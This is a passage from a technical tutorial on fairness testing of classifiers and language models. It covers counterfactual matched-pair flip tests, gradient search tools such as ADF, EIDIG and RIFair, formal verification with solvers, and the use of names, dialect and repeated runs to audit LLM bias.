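Other people might have judged differently, as a class exercise in the same paper suggests. Seventeen students took a man's record, changed the sex to female, and could then change up to seven features to make the prediction unfavorable. Nine succeeded, with between two and seven changes. Fellow students wrote 12 reviews of the results. All 12 accepted the new records as realistic, but six considered them too far from the original. Some students thought that a separated person could still be a husband or wife, while others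 objected to changing someone's country of origin. (The exercise rewarded finding an unfavorable prediction, which may have encouraged large changes.)

### Rules, generators and real people

The most direct remedy is to write rules that change linked features together. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a rule that changes "husband" to "wife" when they flip a person's sex from male to female. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* uses a similar rule of thumb. Such rules are simple to apply and easy to inspect, but somebody has to think of every link. Both papers acknowledge that some of their records may still be unrealistic.

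Many links also have no obvious repair. "Husband" has one counterpart, "wife", and reversing the change restores the original record. But if the tester changes a 45-year-old's age to 18, the record may still contain a doctorate and a divorce, and nobody can say what the equivalent would be for an 18-year-old. Changing the race of someone born in the Philippines raises a different problem, because the new record is unusual but possible. A rule that also changed the birthplace would make the records look typical by removing real kinds of people from the test.

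In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead used a neural network to generate realistic records. They complained that earlier tools could produce absurd cases, such as a loan to a 10-year-old. Their tool, LIMI, uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns lists of random numbers into records, and the other learns to distinguish those records from real ones.

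LIMI generates a million records this way and runs the classifier on them. It then looks for a flat boundary, in the space of random numbers, between the lists that lead to a favorable outcome and those that lead to an unfavorable one. Each list z moves straight to that boundary:

z0 = z − (w·z + c)·w,

where w is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, and c fixes the boundary's position. The flat boundary only approximates the classifier's real one, so LIMI also tries a point slightly to either side. It turns these points back into records and flips the sensitive feature of each. Records near the boundary are the most useful to test, like the bank's applicants who score close to 100.

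Xiao and colleagues scored the realism of the generated records from 0 to 1 by comparing the values in each column, and the relationships between pairs of columns, with those in the original data. LIMI scored above 0.8 in every setting and improved on six other tools by an average of 19.65%.

However, the score covers only the records that LIMI generates, not their partners. LIMI makes each partner by flipping the sensitive feature alone, so even a realistic record of a husband is paired with a record of a female husband. Scoring the partners might not have exposed the problem, because the 13 features that Xiao and colleagues used from the Adult data form 78 pairs. If sex and relationship were completely mismatched and everything else were right, the score would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues did check whether the features were linked and found an average correlation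 of 0.09 in the Adult data, but an average that low can still include one very strong link among many weak ones.

A generator that stays close to the data probably produces few people of kinds that are rare in the data, and a classifier may treat those people worst. Another type of generator could also produce the second record in each pair, given the new sex. But if it had learned that women in the data earn less, it might lower the income in that record while changing "husband" to "wife", and the two records would no longer match.

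A tester can avoid inventing people by comparing only those already in the data, but exact matching works badly for this. Men and women in the Adult data almost never share the value "husband" or "wife", so requiring identical non-sensitive features would exclude nearly everyone with either value.

Situation testing, the method that *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) builds on, compares people whose records are similar but not necessarily identical. If a bank refused a woman's application, the tester might find the ten women and ten men whose records are closest to hers and compare the two groups' refusal rates. If the difference exceeds a chosen limit, the tester flags her case as possible discrimination.

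This comparison uses only real people, and the tester can use recorded decisions without running the classifier. But the method needs a measure of distance between people, which Dwork and colleagues found difficult to define. The ten men will also differ from the woman in income and savings, so a gap in refusals may partly reflect those differences. An unusual applicant may have no close neighbors.

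### When a repair changes a qualification

Repairing a linked feature makes a pair more realistic, but it breaks the rule that only the sensitive feature may differ. The man and the woman now differ in both sex and relationship, and either could explain a difference in outcome.

Sometimes the repair clearly improves the test. The bank that deleted its sex column passed every plain flip test even though it deducted ten points from wives. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well lets the test detect that penalty.

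A hiring example in *Fairness Invariants* is harder to judge. The program reads an applicant's years of experience and the rank of their college, where a lower number is better. It hires everyone from a college ranked 5 or better. It hires anyone else if

experience − college rank > −5.

The program never reads ethnicity, so flipping ethnicity alone can't reveal a failure. But in the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to an applicant's college rank, so the repair changes the rank along with ethnicity. For an applicant with 12 years of experience from a college ranked 16, experience minus rank is −4, and the program hires the applicant. The partner has the same experience but a college ranked 21, so the difference is −9 and the program rejects the partner.

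Among 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 failed in this way. The paper describes them as pairs that differ only in ethnicity, but their colleges differ too. An employer could reply that college quality matters for the job. Perhaps it shouldn't count, since one group has less access to good colleges, but a matched pair can't settle that question because it compares people with equal qualifications, which these applicants don't have.

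One way to separate the two kinds of repair is to ask whether a single neutral term could replace both values and lose only the sensitive feature. If so, the repair is a relabelling. For example, "spouse" could replace "husband" and "wife". *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) notes that the Adult data have a separate column for marital status, and that column already contains such a term, "Married-civ-spouse", which applies to both sexes. No neutral term could replace the ranks 16 and 21 without hiding how good the college was, so changing the rank changes a qualification.

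Some entries contain both a sensitive label and information relevant to the applicant's qualifications. Suppose a job application lists 12 months of maternity leave. "Parental leave" could replace the name, but the length affects how much recent experience the applicant has. The tester should therefore write "12 months of paternity leave" in the pair's other record, even if few fathers take that long. The same criterion could help with text. In *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2024) mask the sensitive words and check that the rest of the two texts means the same.

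If a linked feature is a qualification, the tester can leave it unchanged and accept an unusual record. If the record would be impossible, it is better to drop the pair and report how many were dropped. Changing the qualification as well requires a causal model of what the person would have been like in another group. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that the usual models often get this wrong.

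Even when the repair is only a relabelling, the tester should keep the result of the plain flip. In Yu and colleagues' example, the cleaner's prediction became unfavorable when his sex changed and favorable again when "husband" became "wife". The classifier did respond to sex, but the word "wife" offset the effect. An unmarried woman's record doesn't contain that word, so the same classifier might still treat her worse than an unmarried man.

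## Searching with the same change to both records

The pair in the bank example passed the flip test until the tester lowered both applicants' savings by 15. With a real classifier, the tester has to search for a change like that.

### Moving a pair to the threshold

Take a small classifier that approves a loan if the score

s = 2·x1 + x2 + 0.4·a

is at least 5. Income x1 and savings x2 are in some convenient unit, and a is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. An applicant with x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1 scores 4.0 if a = 0 and 4.4 if a = 1. The classifier refuses both, so the pair passes. Raise x1 by 0.4 in both records, and the scores become 4.8 and 5.2. Now the classifier refuses one applicant and approves the other.

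The search moved the pair to where the threshold falls between their scores. It didn't create the discrimination or make it worse, because the gap between the scores was 0.4 both before and after the change. With savings at 1, the threshold separates the pair only if x1 is at least 1.8 and less than 2. A tester who raised x1 by 0.5 would have skipped this range, and the classifier would have approved both records, with scores of 5.0 and 5.4.

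Random sampling would find such pairs eventually. If x1 and x2 can each be anywhere from 0 to 10, about 1% of the combinations give a discriminatory pair. But real records have a dozen features or more, and a network's output may depend on the sensitive one only for unusual combinations of the others. Huang and colleagues examined four networks trained on bank marketing data. Random sampling had found no age discrimination in any of them, but a more systematic method found a discriminatory pair in each.

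Now let the effect of the sensitive feature depend on income:

s = 2·x1 + x2 + 0.4·a·x1.

The pair's scores start at 4.0 and 4.6. Raising x1 by 0.4 in both records raises the scores to 4.8 and 5.56, so the gap grows from 0.6 to 0.76. The gap is always 0.4·x1, so it is 0 when the applicants have no income and 4 points when x1 is 10. A search can therefore widen the gap as well as shift both scores. For example, raising x1 to 2.4 and lowering x2 to 0 gives scores of 4.8 and 5.76, a gap of 0.96.

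The first classifier is equally biased at every income, although the bias changes decisions only at some incomes. The second is more biased at higher incomes. A tester who sees only approvals and refusals can't easily distinguish them, because under both classifiers a pair passes at x1 = 1.5 and fails at 1.9.

### Following the gradients of both records

Most searches use gradients to choose what to change. The gradient of a score lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases. In the first loan classifier, the gradient is (2, 1) for both applicants. In the second, it is (2, 1) for one and (2.4, 1) for the other. A neural network's gradient varies from record to record, but software with access to the network's weights can calculate it quickly.

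*White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), whose approach later tools followed. ADF clusters similar records in the dataset and draws starting records from each cluster, so that the search covers different kinds of people. It then searches in two phases, one global and one local.

In the global phase, ADF applies the flip test to a starting record. If the record passes, ADF picks the partner whose output differs most from the record's. It then calculates the gradient of the loss for each record, where the loss measures how far an output is from a given label. If the two gradients have the same sign for a feature, ADF moves that feature one step in the direction that increases the loss, in both records. Otherwise, it leaves the feature alone. ADF repeats the flip test after each round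 and stops when the pair fails or the rounds run out.

The choice of partner matters because a search that follows only one record may push both across the threshold together, as raising x1 by 0.5 did in the loan example. The reason for the same-sign rule is less clear, but it seems to be to move the pair to the threshold, where two outputs that are already far apart have a good chance of falling on different sides. *MAFT* gives roughly this explanation for EIDIG, a later tool with the same rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing these features can enlarge the difference between the two outputs, but in the first loan classifier the signs always agree and the gap never changes.

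Zhang and colleagues work through a census record of 13 features, each coded as a whole number, with gender as the sensitive feature. A single round of changes made the pair fail. It altered five non-sensitive features, including weekly working hours, which rose from 40 to 41. ADF also clips values, moving any that fall outside the permitted range to the nearest end of it. The record had the code 100 for native country, meaning that the country was missing. One step down gave 99, and since the dataset has only 40 countries, clipping changed this to 39, the code for a specific country.

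Adding an hour of work to both records is a small change, but changing their country is not. The order of country codes is also arbitrary, so the direction of a gradient calculated from them may be meaningless. After a change of country, the two records still match on their non-sensitive features, but the tester has learned about a rather different person from the one in the dataset.

The local phase starts from a discriminatory pair and looks for others nearby. ADF now wants the two outcomes to stay as they are, so it prefers features with little influence. It picks feature i with a probability proportional to

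1 / (|gi| + |gi′|),

where gi and gi′ are the two records' gradients for that feature. It then moves the feature one step up or down at random. In the first loan classifier, income has twice the influence of savings, so ADF would change savings two times out of three. In the census example, working hours had a 61% chance of selection. ADF picked them, moved them from 41 back to 40, and found another discriminatory pair.

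The number of such pairs a search finds depends heavily on where it starts. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) noted in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* that existing tools drew their starting records at random, either from the whole dataset or from clusters, and that few of these records were already discriminatory. They trained a second model on the same data with the sensitive values altered, applied the flip test to records on which the two models disagreed, and chose a varied set of the records that failed as starting points. Across four existing tools testing the same models, changing only the starting records raised the average number of discriminatory records found from 1,803 to 3,038.

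### Faster searches and searches without the weights

Zhang and Zhang, in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, made ADF's two phases faster by reusing earlier calculations. Their tool, EIDIG, adds momentum to the global phase. Instead of relying on the latest gradient g, it keeps a running total for each record,

M ← 0.5·M + g,

and compares the signs of the two totals. (The factor of 0.5 is the setting that *MAFT* reports as working best.) Suppose a feature's gradient is 2 in one round and −0.5 in the next. The total is 0.5·2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the search continues in its original direction instead of turning back at a small dip. In the local phase, EIDIG recalculates the selection probabilities only every few steps, since a small change to a record usually alters them little.

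ADF and EIDIG both need the network's weights, which a bank may not want to show an outside tester. *MAFT* replaces the calculated gradient with an estimate from queries. The tester raises one feature by a small amount h, runs the model again, and divides the change in output by h:

gi ≈ (f(x + h·ei) − f(x)) / h,

where ei is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. In the first loan classifier, raising x1 from 1.5 to 2.5 takes the score from 4.0 to 6.0, which gives the correct gradient of 2. These trial changes affect one feature of one record at a time and serve only to estimate the gradient. The search then follows EIDIG's procedure and changes both records together.

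A record with n features requires n + 1 runs of the model. *MAFT* submits the n altered copies as a single batch, which makes the estimate almost as fast as a real gradient calculation. A larger step h makes the estimate less accurate, but if h is tiny, rounding can hide the change in output. In *MAFT*'s experiments, the search performed poorly when h was a millionth or less and became stable somewhat above a hundred-thousandth. The paper recommends h = 1, the smallest possible step in its data, where every feature had been converted to categories.

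The method still requires the model's output probabilities. If a bank's system returns only "approved" or "refused", raising a feature slightly will almost never change the answer, so nearly every estimated gradient will be zero.

ADF was reported to find 25 times as many discriminatory records as earlier methods in between a seventh and a half of the time, and EIDIG was later reported to find 19% more than the best earlier method at about twice its speed. These figures are now mostly of historical interest because they describe modest networks on tabular data and depend on the starting records and the search budget. In *MAFT*'s own comparison on 14 tasks, ADF, EIDIG and *MAFT* didn't differ significantly in how many discriminatory records they found, although ADF was slower.

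### Tracking whether the prediction is correct

A search for disagreement alone can't tell a tester which member of the pair the classifier got wrong. RobustFair, the tool that sorts predictions by both accuracy and fairness, uses the correct label to choose its changes. Li and colleagues give it a separate rule for each kind of failure:

| Failure sought | Features it changes | Intended effect on the losses |
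|---|---|---|
| False fair: wrong for both | Gradients have the same sign | Both rise |
| True biased: right for the record, different for its partner | Gradients have different signs | The record's falls, its partner's rises |
| False biased: wrong for the record, different for its partner | Gradients have different signs | The record's rises, its partner's falls |

If a feature's gradient has opposite signs for the two records, changing it moves their scores in opposite directions. If the loan score were 2·x1 + x2 − 3·a·x1, an extra unit of income (x1) would add two points for the applicant with a = 0 and subtract one for the applicant with a = 1. ADF does not change such features. Li and colleagues remark that the rule in ADF and EIDIG closely resembles their own rule for false fair failures, which suggests that the older tools push both records toward the same wrong answer and find a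 disagreement when one record reaches it before the other.

The search in the loan example succeeded this way, but RobustFair's two rules for biased failures would have found nothing. More income and more savings help both applicants, so no feature has opposite signs for the two, and the rules would change nothing. A tester who uses these rules should therefore also run a same-sign search.

RobustFair also has to decide what the correct label is after a change. The dataset gives the right answer for the original applicant, but if the search raises the applicant's income far enough, a correct refusal may become a mistake. For a model trained with squared error, RobustFair first estimates the new loss by adding the effect of each change to the old loss:

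L = (y − f(v))² + Σ gi·Δxi.

It then looks for labels that would produce this loss, f(v_new) ± √|L|, and keeps the one closer to the original label y.

Suppose y is 1 and the output is 0.7, so the loss is 0.09. A change raises the output to 0.8, and the gradient predicts that the loss will fall by 0.06, to 0.03. Two labels would give that loss, about 0.97 and 0.63, and RobustFair keeps 0.97, which is close to the original label. The gradient treats the label as fixed, so for small changes the formula will mostly return the old label. It can't show that a higher income has made somebody creditworthy, so the tester needs outside knowledge of who repays loans.

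### RIFair: one value written into both records

RIFair, from the second version of *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, keeps the original label throughout. Li and colleagues assign a target outcome to each member of the pair and search for a change that brings both outputs closer to their targets.

| Failure sought | Target for the original record, Lv | Target for its partner, Lv′ |
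|---|---|---|
| True biased | Correct label | Wrong label |
| False biased | Wrong label | Correct label |
| False fair | Wrong label | Wrong label |

Starting from a record v and its partner v′, RIFair repeats four operations for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Calculate the gradient of each record's loss, measured against that record's target, and add the two: g = ∇l(f(v), Lv) + ∇l(f(v′), Lv′).
2. Choose the feature i for which g is largest in absolute value.
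3. Choose a realistic replacement value r for that feature. Numbers must stay within set bounds, and categories come from a prepared list of candidates.
4. Write r into feature i of both v and v′.

The records had the same value in feature i before the change, so writing r into both adds the same amount to each. Unlike ADF, which may shift many features by one step each, RIFair replaces the value of one feature per round and can choose a value far from the original.

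The loan example shows how adding the gradients works. Suppose the first classifier converts its score into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e^(5−s)). The original pair then has approval probabilities of 0.27 and 0.35. Let refusal be the correct answer, and let the tester start from the applicant with a = 0 and look for a true biased failure. The targets are refusal (0) for that applicant and approval (1) for the partner. With the usual logarithmic loss, each record's gradient is its probability minus its target, multiplied by (2, 1):

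g = (0.27 − 0)·(2, 1) + (0.35 − 1)·(2, 1) ≈ (−0.75, −0.38).

The number for income is negative and larger in magnitude, so raising income lowers the total loss. The total is lowest at x1 = 1.9, where the threshold is halfway between the two scores, 4.8 and 5.2. If the target for both records is approval, the total loss keeps falling as income rises, and at x1 = 2 the classifier wrongly approves both.

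A false biased failure cannot occur here, because the classifier would have to approve the applicant with a = 0 and refuse the partner, who always scores higher. If the tester had started from the partner instead, the same two outcomes, 4.8 refused and 5.2 approved, would have counted as false biased. The name of a biased failure therefore depends partly on which member of the pair was in the dataset.

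Li and colleagues' formal definition of robust individual fairness allows a perturbation to change any feature, including sensitive ones, but their algorithm changes only non-sensitive features that the two records share. (A later version lets the records change separately.) The algorithm must exclude sensitive features because writing "female" into both records, for example, would make them identical and leave nothing to compare.

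The wider definition is also stricter. The classifier must be exactly right about the perturbed record but has some leeway on that record's partners, in proportion to their distance from it. If a perturbation can also change sex, each partner can become the perturbed record, so the leeway disappears. Even an exhaustive search with shared non-sensitive changes might therefore miss a violation of the property as defined.

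RIFair produced unfair outcomes for more records than ADF did in all seven models that Li and colleagues tested. But the outcomes labeled "false" should be read with the same caution as RobustFair's estimated labels. If RIFair raises a refused applicant's income and the classifier then approves both members of the pair, RIFair counts the approvals as errors, though the bank might consider them correct. Identifying a disagreement between the members doesn't require knowing the correct decision.

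### The size and direction of the change

Li and colleagues use two measures to describe how a pair comes apart. The perturbation impact index (PII) is the size of the change in a record's output, divided by the size of the change to the record:

PII = |Δf| / ‖δ‖.

The perturbation impact direction (PID) is +1 if the output rose and −1 if it fell. When x1 rises by 0.4 in the first loan classifier, both scores rise by 0.8, so both records have a PII of 2 and a PID of +1. In the second classifier, the PIDs still match, but the PIIs are 2 and 2.4.

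Li and colleagues found that the members of a pair often moved in the same direction but by different amounts. They illustrate this with two 16-year-old girls whose records are identical except for race. The classifier predicts employment from a written description, and the table shows the probability it gave to the wrong answer. The classifier predicts whichever answer has a probability above 0.5.

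| | Original record | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After the true biased search | 0.419 | 0.525 |
| After the false biased search | 0.553 | 0.490 |
| After the false fair search | 0.548 | 0.612 |

Every search raised both probabilities. In the true biased search, the partner started further from the wrong answer but reached it first, because her probability rose by 0.42 and the other girl's by 0.30. The false biased search used a different change, and the original record's probability rose more. So neither girl's record was more sensitive in general.

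A record's decision changes once its output has moved far enough to reach the threshold. The same change can lead to different decisions for two records because it moves their outputs by different amounts or because the outputs started at different distances from the threshold. In the first loan classifier, the change moves both scores equally, so the decisions differ only because of the starting distances.

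PIIs can also differ because of the scale on which the tester measures the output. The first loan classifier's scores both rise by 0.8, but the approval probabilities rise from 0.27 to 0.45 and from 0.35 to 0.55. The second increase is slightly larger only because probabilities change fastest near 0.5. A tester should therefore repeat the calculation with the raw scores, if the model provides them, before concluding that the effect of income depends on sex or race.

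### Proving that a region contains no discriminatory pair

A search that finds nothing can't prove that a classifier is fair. For the first loan classifier, algebra can rule out infinitely many applicants without testing any of them. A pair is discriminatory exactly when 2·x1 + x2 is at least 4.6 and less than 5, so nobody with an x1 of 2.5 or more can belong to one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) presents this kind of exact verification alongside random sampling and local search as a way to audit individual fairness.

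Solvers can extend the approach to neural networks because many are built from simple pieces, such as the ReLU, a common type of neuron that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the solver fixes whether each neuron is on or off, the rest of the network is linear. Akash and colleagues represent each neuron's state with a variable that is 0 or 1. They join two copies of the network, as Huang and colleagues do, and have the solver find the largest possible difference between the outputs.

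The search is difficult because the number of on-off patterns can double with every added neuron. *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) makes the problem smaller by dividing the input space into parts and pruning the network separately for each part. If the solver finishes on a part, it returns a certificate or a counterexample for that part.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates with ranges instead of solving exactly. Its example is a small hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience, giving 60 possible people and 30 matched pairs. FairQuant passes the whole range of women through the network, then the whole range of men, to get a range of outputs for each. If both output ranges lie on the same side of the threshold, the network treats every pair in the region equally. If they lie on opposite sides, it discriminates within every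 pair. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the region and repeats the calculation.

At first, FairQuant could not decide the full set of 30 pairs. After one split, it certified the 12 pairs with interview scores of 4 or 5, and after another it certified the six pairs with a score of 3, so at least 60% of the pairs were provably safe. The undecided pairs included a real failure, in which the network accepted the woman and rejected the man although both had an interview score of 1 and three years of experience. Because the ranges are slightly too wide, the certified share is a lower bound, and the regions around the threshold, where the discriminatory pairs are, need the most splitting.

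Kim and colleagues also explain why tools that verify stability are a poor substitute for a fairness verifier. These tools try to prove that every record in a region receives the same outcome. If the region includes all applicants, only a classifier that gives everyone the same outcome can pass. A fairness verifier has to allow different outcomes for different qualifications, and compare outcomes only within each pair.

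A certificate covers only what the solver checked. *CertiFair* (2022) compared fairness around given records with fairness over the whole input space, using a network trained on the Adult data, and found that checking only around given records could lead to wrong conclusions about the model. What a certificate guarantees also depends on the tolerance. Akash and colleagues call a network fair if the two outputs never differ by more than 0.05, but outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 meet that standard and fall on different sides of a 0.5 threshold.

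Their results for two bank marketing networks are more puzzling. They describe both networks as certified fair, yet Fairify found discriminatory cases in both in the same experiments. In one of the two, the outputs spread over about five bands of 0.05 each, which is too far for the tolerance to explain. Perhaps the solver reached its time limit of 100 seconds before finishing. Whatever the cause, a valid counterexample disproves a certificate for the same model and rule, so a search is worth running even on a certified network.

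Time limits are a serious constraint. Huang and colleagues set the weights on age to zero in five networks, so that age could not affect the result, and gave their solver-based tool 30 minutes for each. It proved one network fair in 40 seconds and another two seconds before the limit, but reached no conclusion on the other three. The tool was more useful for finding failures. Retraining a network on pairs found by ADF had lowered the share of discriminatory records in random samples from 9.3% to 2.6%, and retraining with EIDIG had lowered it to about 1%, but the tool still found a discriminatory pair in each retrained network.

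Akash and colleagues combine a solver with random search. They use the solver to find discriminatory pairs, search at random from those pairs, and return to the solver when the search stops making progress. Their solver tended to find pairs in different parts of the input space, often near the edge of a fair region, whereas Fairify's pairs were usually close together. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead builds the guarantee into training, because verification doesn't make an unfair model fairer.

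Recent tools still work mainly with small models. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested two networks trained on the Adult data, with 24 and 50 hidden neurons. When only the sensitive feature could change, they certified 89% and 87% of the records, respectively. When the other features could also vary by up to 0.10, the shares fell to 22% and 27%, and the time per record for the larger network rose from under a second to 99 seconds.

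The first pair of figures adds little to a plain flip test. The second pair partly measures stability, because Tumlin and colleagues check whether outcomes stay similar throughout a record's neighborhood. NNV3 can't yet handle attention, the mechanism at the core of most language models.

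## Applying the test to text and language models

Before flipping the sensitive feature of a text, a tester has to decide which words express it. Every sentence of a short biography can reveal a person's sex, whereas a loan form records it in one column.

### Masking the sensitive words

The usual method starts from a list of sensitive words, grouped by category. Software blanks out every listed word, so "he is a nurse" becomes "___ is a nurse". It then fills the gap with another word from the same category, giving "she is a nurse". Two texts form a matched pair if they are identical once the sensitive words are blanked out.

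Li and colleagues show this with a biography of an economist. The original begins "He specializes in development economics" and then mentions his doctorate and his work for the World Bank. The paired version uses "she" and "her" throughout but keeps the same degree and jobs.

Even simple swaps have to account for grammar. "Her" becomes "his" in "her degree" but "him" in "the bank hired her". Li and colleagues' pseudocode draws a replacement for each word separately. This does no harm with "he" and "she", but a text that mentions someone's race twice could end up with two different races unless the tester fixes the choice for the whole text. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules that swap the demographic words and adjust the grammar to match.

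Other facts in the text can make a substitution false. "She was the first woman to chair the department" becomes "He was the first man to chair the department", which is grammatical but almost certainly untrue. A medical history that mentions a pregnancy has the same problem as the female husbands in the Adult data. A word list won't catch these cases, so somebody has to read the pairs or write extra rules.

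Sometimes a language model should answer differently when a demographic detail in the prompt changes. For example, a man and a woman who ask about contraception may need different advice. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and sorted them into three groups: those that should get the same response, those where a correct response needs the demographic information, and those where either would be acceptable. They concede that these labels rest on contestable judgments. A tester looking for discriminatory pairs should use only the first group.

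### Names, dialect and colleges

Résumés rarely state an applicant's race, so testers usually signal it with a name. Names also suggest other traits, such as age and social class. A tester who uses only one name per group can't tell whether a model responded to the group or to something particular about the name.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked language models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10, using two names for each combination of race and sex. Google's gemma3 seemed to rate white men slightly lower than everyone else, but almost all of the difference came from one name. The other groups averaged 0.133 points above Greg Baker and only 0.010 above Todd Walsh. The effect was tiny and not statistically significant after correction, but a tester who had used only Greg Baker for white men could not have traced it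 to his name.

Using many names reduces the problem. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups. It treats the group labels as shorthand for what the names signal, since a name doesn't establish a person's race.

Dialect is harder to isolate because it can affect any part of a sentence. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had a model translate requests for advice into African American Vernacular English. One translation began "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". A request and its translation fail the masking check because they still differ after every listed word is removed. Dialect is also an imperfect indicator of race, since many Black people don't speak this one and some non-Black people do.

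Tonneau and colleagues compared dialect with three other cues: a name, an explicit statement of race, and an earlier conversation with a user from the group. They sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law to three models. They measured how each cue shifted the answers from those given without any cue, then calculated how closely the shifts from different cues agreed.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
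|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, name and explicit statement | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversation and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The kind of cue affected the answers more than the group did. Format probably explains part of this, because the names and the explicit statements both appeared in a short note before the question, and adding any note may shift a model's answers. But the choice of cue also changed conclusions about bias. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues suggested that the model favored Black users and others suggested the opposite. A tester making a claim about race therefore needs several kinds of cue and should report the results for each separately.

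In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed the names from résumés and signalled race through a college instead. They added membership in an alumni technology network from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models they tested favored applicants from the historically Black colleges.

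Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of similar standing in the same cities, but they acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or an academic focus. Their best evidence that race was involved came from editing the models' activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Using a separate set of prompts, they found the direction in which the activations differed between Black and white people. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction, and the college gap shrank considerably.

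### Rewording without changing the meaning

A search also needs a way to make small changes to the non-sensitive words. In a table, the tester can lower savings by 15. The natural equivalent for text is to replace a word with a synonym, which software has to identify.

Embedding similarity is a common way to decide whether one word can replace another. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents how people use a word, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. "China" and "Guangzhou" have similar embeddings, so a filter based on this measure lets one replace the other, even though a person from China may never have been to Guangzhou.

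The version of RIFair presented at the KDD conference in 2026 uses entailment instead. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Li and colleagues first turn each tabular record into sentences using a template. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then proposes 10 to 20 strict synonyms for a word. RIFair puts each candidate into the sentence, and a second model, DeBERTa-v3-Large, estimates the probability of entailment in each direction. RIFair keeps the candidate if

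P(original ⇒ new) × P(new ⇒ original) ≥ 0.8.

If the two probabilities are equal, each has to be at least 0.89 for RIFair to accept the substitution. Suppose the entailment model gives a probability of 0.98 that someone from Guangzhou is from China, but only 0.05 that someone from China is from Guangzhou. The product is 0.049, so RIFair rejects the substitution.

Li and colleagues compared the two filters on the Adult data. The resistance rate is the share of tested records for which the search found no failure.

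| | Entailment in both directions | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence of the original and new texts | 0.978 | 0.330 |
| Resistance rate | 0.694 | 0.513 |

With the looser filter, the search succeeded on 48.7% of records instead of 30.6%, which makes the model look much worse. Some of the extra failures shouldn't count against the model, since it may have good reason to give a different answer about a different place. But a strict filter also gives the search fewer words to try, which would raise the resistance rate even if every rejected word were a perfect synonym. Giving both searches the same number of candidates would help separate the two effects.

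Text that passes the entailment filter can still be bad English. One edit replaced "28" with "28 years of age" in a template that continued "years old". Another replaced a capital gain of "0" with "no capital gain manifestation". The search also changed "Female" to "Lady", although sex was one of the sensitive features. A tester could prevent that by excluding every word on the masking list from the search. (This version can also give the two members of a pair different synonyms, so their non-sensitive wording may no longer match.)

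The edits in RIFair's earlier version were cruder. The search changed "Grade 10" to "Grade degree" and replaced the age with a marker for an unknown word before the model gave different predictions for the two 16-year-old girls discussed above, whose records differed only in race. Both descriptions received the same edits, so the model did respond to race. But no applicant would submit such a description, and the result is weak evidence of how the model treats people who state their age.

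### Random answers and repeated runs

The bank's classifier always gives the same answer for the same record. A language model usually picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can lead to approval once and refusal the next time. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model pick the most probable word, but doesn't always remove the variation. Young and Matthews cite work by Atil and colleagues, who found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models configured to be deterministic.

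Suppose a model approves a man's application with probability p and his female partner's with probability q. If the tester runs each prompt once, the outcomes differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If p and q are both 0.9, a single flip test would indicate discrimination in 18% of pairs, even though sex has no effect.

Young and Matthews call the rate at which the answer changes when the same prompt is run twice the noise floor. Subtracting it to correct for random variation hides real differences. Suppose the model approves the man's prompt with probability p = 0.9 and the woman's with probability q = 0.8. The outcomes then differ in 26% of pairs. Two runs of the man's prompt differ 18% of the time and two runs of the woman's 32%, so the average floor is 25%. The excess is one percentage point, although the model approves the man ten percentage points more often. In general, the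 excess over the average floor is (p − q)², which is very small unless the gap is large.

A better approach is to run each prompt many times and compare the approval rates directly. To measure this ten-point gap to within five points at 95% confidence, the tester would need about 384 runs of each prompt. Most audits instead spread their runs over many cases, which also shows whether the gap holds beyond a single case.

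Young and Matthews measured the noise floor for four models that run on local hardware. The models decided whether to recommend a strong opioid, and the table shows how often their decisions changed. A seed is a number that fixes a model's random choices.

| Model | Same prompt, different seeds | Different patient, different seeds | Different patient, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma3 12B | 8.3% | 11.8% | 7.6% |
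| qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| ministral-3 14B | 16.0% | 18.9% | 8.6% |
| llama3.2 3B | 11.0% | 9.2% | 2.9% |

Ministral-3 changed its treatment in 18.9% of pairs, but most of those changes would probably have happened even if the patient's name had stayed the same. Without the first column of figures, the name would seem to have caused them all. Using the same seed for both patients removed much of the noise in three of the four models. But in Young and Matthews' larger study, half of the 22 setups that accepted a seed showed no benefit from sharing one, and some hosted models didn't accept seeds.

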